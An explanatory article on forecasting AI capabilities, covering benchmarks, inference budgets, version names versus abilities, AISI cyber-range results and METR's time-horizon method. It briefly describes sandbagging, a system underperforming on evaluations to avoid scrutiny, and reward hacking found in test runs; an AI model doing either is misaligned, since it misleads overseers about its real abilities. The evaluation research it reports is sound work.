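# Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, and preparing for it

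## What a capability forecast is made of

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. AI companies do it to plan products and safety measures, governments do it to write rules, and a few research groups do it full time. Forecasters use test results, records of how much computing power goes into AI, and the judgement of people who follow the field closely. Much of the interest comes from safety, because protections take months or years to build. A company that wants its computers to be secure by the time its AI systems are worth stealing has to start work based on a forecast.

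People who disagree about the future of AI are often predicting different things but calling them by the same name. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces much of the apparent disagreement to this, though it finds that plenty of disagreement remains once the definitions match. This section therefore starts by defining the terms.

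### What a test measures

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It is a neural network with millions or billions of internal numbers, which training has adjusted so that the network turns inputs, such as text, into useful outputs. A *system* is a model together with its tools, instructions, surrounding software and budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Testers always test a system, even when they publish the result under the model's name.

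A capability forecast involves two kinds of computing power. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 by the end of 2025. *Inference compute* is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. Training compute is largely settled by the time a model reaches its users, but whoever runs the system can increase inference compute by letting it work longer.

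How much a larger token budget raises scores depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models far larger budgets than testers normally allow and ran them on five *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points when the budget increased from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge across many subjects, scores rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 tokens and 5 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark where the usual budget is already generous, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. The spread in the two large gains was almost as wide as the gains themselves,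 and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report a curve in place of a single score. For a pass-or-fail benchmark the curve is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1[κᵢ ≤ t]

where N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i ever succeeds and 0 if it never does, κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first succeeded, and the bracketed term equals 1 once t has reached that number. S(t) is then the share of attempts that succeed within t tokens, and an ordinary published score is the height of the curve at one budget that somebody picked. The curve is a generous measure, though. An attempt could include up to 999 submitted answers, any one of which earned full credit, and in half of the runs the model learned after each answer whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam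 the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who needs one answer and cannot check it will get less than the curve suggests.

A model's score also depends on the software around it, called a *scaffold*, which gives the model tools and runs it step by step. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which a strong model wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, on puzzles about what people believe and what they think others believe. The weaker model's results improved by a large and reliable margin. The remaining failures clustered in puzzles with deeply nested beliefs and deception, and in inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. The strong model could not fully reduce the reasoning in these cases to rules.

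*Elicitation* means choosing the prompts, scaffold, budget and number of tries to get a model's best performance on a test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. This matters to forecasters because they fit trends to scores from different years. If testers tried harder in the later years, part of the rise in scores comes from better elicitation rather than more capable models.

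Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. Once leading models passed 90% on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions, it could measure little further progress. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, a shorter period than most forecasts people care about cover. Even a new benchmark gives only indirect evidence of capability. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that treating a score as proof of capability already assumes some theory of what being capable at the task means.

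### Capability, tendency and use

A *capability* is what a system can do when it is well set up and has a stated budget, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion).

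A system's tendency to act in a certain way is separate from its capability. A system that can write working malware may refuse every request for it, while another may always comply but produce code that does not run. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. A forecast that systems will be able to break into a hospital network by some date therefore does not predict whether any system will do so unprompted. A system's tendencies can also distort tests of its capability. It may perform below its real capability on an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions, which Bengio and colleagues call "sandbagging". Its score is then only a lower bound on its capability.

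Real-world use is different again and usually comes later. Coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and doctors' training. The absence of diagnostic AI from a hospital is therefore weak evidence about what diagnostic AI can do.

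### Three stages, three dates

Sarma and colleagues describe the gap between ability and use in three stages. *Capability existence* is when any system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when the capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation onset* is when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

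Driverless taxis show how far apart the dates can be. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), robotaxis had already been shown to be technically feasible, so the date for the capability is in the past. Large services were running in selected American and Chinese cities, but software and set-up costs held back the rest, and the Forum expected large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035. A broad shift in how people travel, such as away from private cars, would follow large-scale deployment, and the Forum gave no year for it. The answer to when cars will drive themselves therefore depends on whether the question is about the capability, its large-scale deployment or its effect on how people travel.

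Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

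The length of these gaps is contested. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of launch. But ChatGPT's growth shows how fast a capability can reach users, while the delay with electricity came after factories had begun to adopt it. Rapid uptake of AI therefore does not by itself show that the economic effects will be rapid too.

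For safety, the most important date is usually when a capability first exists. A system that can find and exploit flaws in critical software is dangerous as soon as one person misuses it, so Sarma and colleagues want safety and security measures to track capability, while labour and education policy can track economic effects. Safety forecasts therefore have to cover the *frontier*, the most capable systems in existence at a given date, whether or not they have been released.

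### The four parts of a usable forecast

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debate about AI is full of bold claims but rarely produces forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. To address this, they ask a panel of 339 experts forecasting questions every month. Such a forecast needs a checkable target, a measure of progress towards it, a rule for deciding when it has been reached, and a statement of uncertainty.

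One of the panel's questions has all four parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The quantity is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a system is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. The evaluation group METR supplies the measurements and the rule for calculating the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff fit a curve of success against task length and find where the curve crosses 80%. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach the eight-hour mark by 2030, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record)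 gave even odds by 2028.

When a target is hard to measure, the forecast depends more on the rule for deciding whether it has been met. The same survey described AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all economically useful desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panel agree that it has. Anyone can check the vote, and everyone knows that the remaining vagueness lies in the panellists' judgement. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, *if* it happens, a median year of 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so a headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

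Forecasts this specific can be proved wrong. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A prediction that AI would "keep getting better at coding" would have been correct, but it wouldn't have shown that the median expert had underestimated the pace of progress.

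### From "AI will soon do research" to a forecast

OpenAI has made this vague claim somewhat more specific. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026 OpenAI declared the intern goal met. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

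That is a target with a date, and far better than "soon". But the definition has no pass mark, "plausible" is not a probability, and the company judged the outcome itself, by what Fortune (2026) called "its own metrics". A version of the 2028 goal with all four parts might read:

> By 31 March 2028, at least one AI system, released or not, will complete 80% of a set of 50 unpublished AI research projects, each of which would take a skilled researcher about a month. The system must get from the research question to the written result without human help, and the computing bill may not exceed a researcher's pay for the same month. An evaluator outside the company chooses the projects, and expert referees grade the results without knowing who or what produced them. Until then, the evaluator publishes the share of projects completed every six months. The probability is 30% by the end of 2027,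 40% by the target date, and 75% by the end of 2030.

The percentages are placeholders, not anyone's estimates. The ban on human help matters because without it, the forecast could come true while people were still doing the hard parts. In OpenAI's data for the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

The choice of what to measure matters just as much. OpenAI reports that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. This number measures use, so it could triple with no gain in capability if researchers left more agents running. OpenAI also cautions that the overall pace of research probably will not keep up with such metrics. The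 share of tasks that agents finish without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person, is harder to collect but measures capability much more directly.

### Forecast, projection, scenario

The forecast above gives an outcome and its probability, so that someone can score it later. A *projection* describes what follows if a trend or model continues to hold. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes clear that it is projecting when it describes "naively extrapolating" its trend to systems that can handle a month of work.

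A projection becomes a forecast only when somebody says how likely its condition is to hold. For example, Bengio and colleagues, writing on evidence up to December 2025, put the 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach three hours after about 2.6 doublings, or 18 months, around the middle of 2027. But METR's measurement for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, added on 8 May 2026, was already 3 hours and 6 minutes. The arithmetic was correct, but the seven-month doubling had not held.

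A *scenario* is a consistent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible, and no single outcome could prove the set wrong.

Forecasters use several methods. Trend extrapolation extends a line through past measurements, such as time horizons or a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one estimate of general ability. Input models estimate capability from computing power, data and better algorithms. Feedback models add the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets combine many people's probabilities. Scenario analysis compares several possible futures and which plans would work in each.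 Companies and governments can then tie the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that call for stronger safety measures.

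## Why version names are a poor guide to what a system can do

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on every AI company to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. They did not define "more powerful" or propose a test for it.

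Sam Altman answered the letter on 13 April, speaking by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman said the company was not and would not be "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He added that it was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that had safety issues the letter had left out. AIwire (2023) noted that he did not elaborate on what those things were. By the end of the year GPT-5 was in training, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could get a GPT-5 upgrade as soon as this summer*.

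The signatories were worried about any system above a certain level of ability, but Altman's statement covered only a system with a particular name. It could be true even if OpenAI made GPT-4 itself more powerful than it already was.

James Vincent's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (The Verge, 2023) uses the exchange to describe the "fallacy of version numbers", the mistaken belief that each new number marks a definite and steady gain in capability. People pick up the habit from phones, whose version numbers are really marketing tools. In AI, Vincent finds it among people who expect superintelligence within a few years because the numbers keep going up, some of whom draw graphs with axes marked only "progress" and "time". The same habit can also falsely reassure people. OpenAI was connecting GPT-4 to the internet and could have released a GPT-4.5 before any GPT-5,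 so the fact that it wasn't training GPT-5 was weak evidence about what its systems would soon be able to do. Vincent wanted the safety debate to focus on demonstrations of what systems can and can't do, and on predictions of how that will change.

When a company numbers its models in sequence, the higher number usually belongs to the better model. But the numbers don't show how much better it is, which a forecaster also needs to know, and they are useless for comparing different companies' models.

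### How names and abilities come apart

Companies choose the version numbers, sometimes very late. Tom's Guide reported that in 2024 Altman promised an "amazing model" that year but said "I don't know what we will call it". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists GPT-4o and a mini version of it, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 as OpenAI's releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5, and the names o1 and o3 don't follow the GPT numbering.

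People treated GPT-5 as a milestone. In February 2025 a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that pure scaling of data and computing power "didn't even get us to GPT-5, let alone GPT-6". Yet OpenAI could have named o1 GPT-5, which would have removed the critic's evidence without changing the technology. Measurements covering the same period show rapid progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the 80% time horizon of leading models on cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

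A model can also change while its name stays the same. For part of 2026, the AI company Anthropic used the name Claude Mythos Preview for two *checkpoints*, or saved states of a model at different points in its training. AISI tested both on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for staging attacks. The earlier checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. It also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

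With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. Better evidence comes from an index that the research group Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the newer Mythos checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and the earlier Mythos checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5.

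Commentators disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks or no better. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because some of the sceptics were relying on results from the earlier checkpoint. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which improved only modestly on the newer Mythos Preview. The larger gain had come between the two checkpoints that were both called Mythos Preview.

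McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget can raise a model's score without retraining. In its cyber tests, AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models from different years. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

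AISI found the same pattern in tests on a wider set of tasks. Models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when given a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Recent models benefit most from large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate how much a new model improves on an old one. AISI also uses a simple scaffold and expects that a stronger one would raise scores further.

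The most capable model in a company may have no public name, or a name that means nothing to outsiders yet. OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities under a safety policy, and it rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". While its next model, Astra, was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a rating of "Critical", the level above. Without that announcement, anyone who went by the product list would have judged OpenAI's abilities by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also had stronger models than the ones it sells. A pause or law that applies only to released products does not cover such models, although employees can already use them and thieves could steal them.

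### Zero Energy, a worked example

A result AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows how much information a fair claim about capability needs. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. It has much stronger protections than AISI's earlier ranges, which were weakly defended, and its builders planted no way in. To solve it, a model has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network with no human help. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

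Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the simulation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

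Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and that the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no login details.

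AISI regards its findings as a minimum because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the model could also improve the results. It hasn't yet tested models from other companies on Zero Energy, so their absence from the results is not evidence that they would fail.

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts may still fail sometimes. With a true success rate of 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. It is therefore safer to say that it worked every time AISI tried than that it always works.

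A headline might reduce all this to "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company network". The headline would be true of one network. What it leaves out would change most readers' conclusions:

- **System.** AISI tested the model without its safeguards. A customer who buys access to GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same name and a more restricted system.
- **Conditions.** With nobody responding to the attack, the test gives little idea of how the model would fare against an alert security team.
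- **Task.** Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could do so on their own at some share of British companies, given the security practices his agency often meets.
- **Success rate.** A model that succeeds once in 50 tries and one that succeeds 12 times in 12 both "can" do the task.
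- **Cost.** GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate here, so only time and money separate them. At $168 a run, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000.
- **Date.** The machines on the range had no security updates from September 2026 or later, and defenders have had time to improve since.

With those six items filled in, the claim reads:

In tests that AISI reported on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, took administrative control of the research section of the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. It had no human help or internet access. Nobody defended the network, and a set-up error let the model start with access to internal systems but no login details. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

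This is four sentences where the headline had one, but it is short enough for a law, a news story or a safety report. AISI's work on task length gives a shorter version. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble the ones in AISI's test set. That condition is easy to forget and probably matters most when somebody applies the number to the real world.

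Claims that a system *cannot* do something need these details even more. One success in a fair test proves that a system has the capability under those conditions, whereas a hundred failures show only that the scaffold and budget used weren't enough. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the Zero Energy range in this set-up, which does not show that it cannot solve it.

The same form helps with forecasts. Haigh thinks "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities" will probably appear during 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. "Astra-comparable" has the same weakness as "more powerful than GPT-4", although this time there is a test result to compare with. People could score a more specific forecast, such as that by the end of 2027 an open-weight model will solve Zero Energy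 in at least half of its runs, from the same starting position and for no more than $500 a run. (Haigh gave no such figures.) To score it, AISI would have to keep the December version of the range, because it plans to correct the starting position in later versions.

### "AGI" and "Super Intelligence"

Broad labels such as AGI cause more trouble than version names, which at least refer to a particular product. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a panel vote to define AGI, while Microsoft and OpenAI wrote a definition based on profit into their contracts, according to The Decoder. Under that definition, a company could get closer to AGI by finding more customers for a system it already has. Altman said in 2025 that systems had "well surpassed" the definition many people would once have given, but he disagreed with those who thought AGI had already arrived. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief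 executive, dismissed the debate as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

Depending on the definition of AGI, "AGI by 2030" could be a prediction about expert opinion, a company's finances or the ability to do most human work, and a single system could meet one definition but not the others. The label is still useful as a rough name for a subject.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in virtually every field, but the order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The new term therefore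 covers every system that meets that definition, however modest its abilities.

In a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the White House justified the change by saying that the name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". But the order sets no test or level of performance that a system must meet. It asks the president's science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's leading systems. The legal definitions have not changed in the meantime, though Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects the new wording to cause difficulties for organisations with AI compliance programmes.

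The confusion matters in practice because other people are trying to regulate superintelligence in the older sense. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, with more than 134,000 signatures, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders has co-sponsored a bill to ban it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Under the federal meaning, both proposals would outlaw developing AI in general, which their supporters did not ask for. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

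This matters particularly to forecasters. A prediction made in August 2026 that the US government would be using superintelligence by the end of the year would have come true, on a literal reading, when Trump signed the order, even though no system gained any ability that day.

### What names are good for

Version names are still useful for identifying what a company released and which company is responsible for the consequences. If a model causes harm, a court needs to know which model it was and who made it, and it can't learn that from a list of abilities. Names are also easy to check. A regulator can find out from a price list whether OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra.

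Checking a capability is harder than checking a version name. Under OpenAI's policy, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Someone has to decide how many is "many" and which systems count as hardened, then spend weeks on tests. Even with full access to its own model, OpenAI could say only that it could not rule the level out.

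The tests are also less reliable than their precise-looking numbers suggest. AISI's estimates for long cyber tasks rest on those same six tasks and only a few timings from human experts. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so it is at the limit of what the set can measure. AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. Zero Energy, for example, was built with expert help and still run with an error in its starting position. Someone who wants to know whether a rule applies to their product could reasonably prefer a version name to these test results.

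Still, a rule that only lists names easily becomes outdated. A restriction on "GPT-6 Astra" would not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the same range for about 60% less money. Lawmakers who want a criterion that they can check and that a company cannot change by renaming a product have often used training compute instead.

Names and tests work better together. Separate groups can pool their results only because they refer to the same model. The security firm Irregular also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests that include FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, where they must carry an attack through from planning to completion. Combining the numbers from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with AISI's gives a small capability profile for each name:

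| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy (Irregular) | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium (Irregular) | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard (Irregular) | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite (Irregular) | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |

Across the wider set of tests, the new model improved greatly but unevenly, and there was a class of tasks that neither model could do. Zero Energy alone would make the old model look helpless and the new one unstoppable. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which raises doubts about the tests.

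A profile is reliable only if the name identifies the exact checkpoint. Epoch AI cleared up much of the Mythos confusion by labelling one checkpoint "Early" and the other "April" and listing the results for each. Each entry in the profile also needs to include the test's conditions, cost and date, and the developer or an outside tester has to repeat the tests when the model, its tools or its usual budget changes. A law could then use the name to determine who is responsible and the profile to determine which protections the model needs.

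A profile of a system's test scores answers most of the practical objections to capability claims, but not the objection that the tests are imperfect. It covers only the abilities somebody thought to test, and its scores can become too low even if the model doesn't change, because users find better scaffolds or pay for longer runs. Models kept inside a company are the hardest case, because outsiders may not know they exist. OpenAI's warning about Astra shows that a developer can publish part of a profile before release, but OpenAI decided when to publish it and how much to include.

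## Measuring capability on a scale that can be projected

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs one quantity that testers have measured the same way for several years. Benchmark scores rarely provide it, because each benchmark distinguishes between models only within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives examples of models below and above that range. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was a much better model. The far stronger o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

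Scores can mislead even within the useful range. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year and its score follows an S-shaped curve, as benchmark scores roughly do. The yearly scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress would seem to be speeding up to someone who saw only the first four scores and slowing down to someone who saw only the last four.

Once a benchmark is saturated, testers move to a harder one, whose scores don't continue the old trend line. MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six models that took both tests. In raw percentages, each extra point on MMLU went with about 1.3 extra points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), the relationship was close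 to one-for-one. Six models are too few to show which conversion is better, so a trend line through both tests depends partly on which one the forecaster chooses.

Two scales are meant to outlast any one benchmark: METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index.

### The time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

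Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, spent a total of 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at these tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. This average uses the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would in an ordinary average. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

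METR then chooses a scaffold for the model, adjusts it on a small practice set, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Staff check the runs for reward hacking, where a model gets the points without doing the task, and correct the scores. Every run is counted as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR bases the pass mark on what people achieved.

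The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

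METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two horizons determine the whole logistic curve. The logistic function equals 0.8 when its input is ln 4, or 1.39. The horizons are 720 and 70 minutes, and ln(720/70) is 2.33, so the slope is 1.39/2.33, or about 0.595.

For a task that takes a person four hours, ln(720/240) is 1.10. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.65, and σ(0.65) gives a predicted success rate of about 66%. The same calculation gives about 40% for a 24-hour task. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which is why the 50% and 80% horizons are so far apart. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with between a sixth and a quarter for the models in the 2025 paper.

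The hours in a 12-hour time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task also can't be just a collection of short ones, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying is unlikely to help a user whose task is one the model always fails.

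The method compares models with people who are new to the project. When METR tried it on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results were in line with the contractors' times. Work that takes a company's own engineer an hour could therefore count as a task of 5 to 18 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ enormously.

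### When the hard tasks run out

In early 2026 METR replaced its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

The new tasks changed the 50% time horizons of models METR had already measured. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By August the published figure for Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that choices in the analysis matter more as the task set becomes saturated.

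The uncertainty is greatest for the best models, which forecasters care about most. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few were left. By February, even the enlarged task set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Most of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above 16 hours.

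These intervals account for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but not for uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added that uncertainty, and the intervals became 14% wider. A consistent error would have a larger effect. If METR's timings were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

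Errors like these mostly affect all models in the same direction. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, for example, every model's horizon would be too long. A forecaster can therefore trust comparisons between models on the same tasks more than any one model's horizon in hours.

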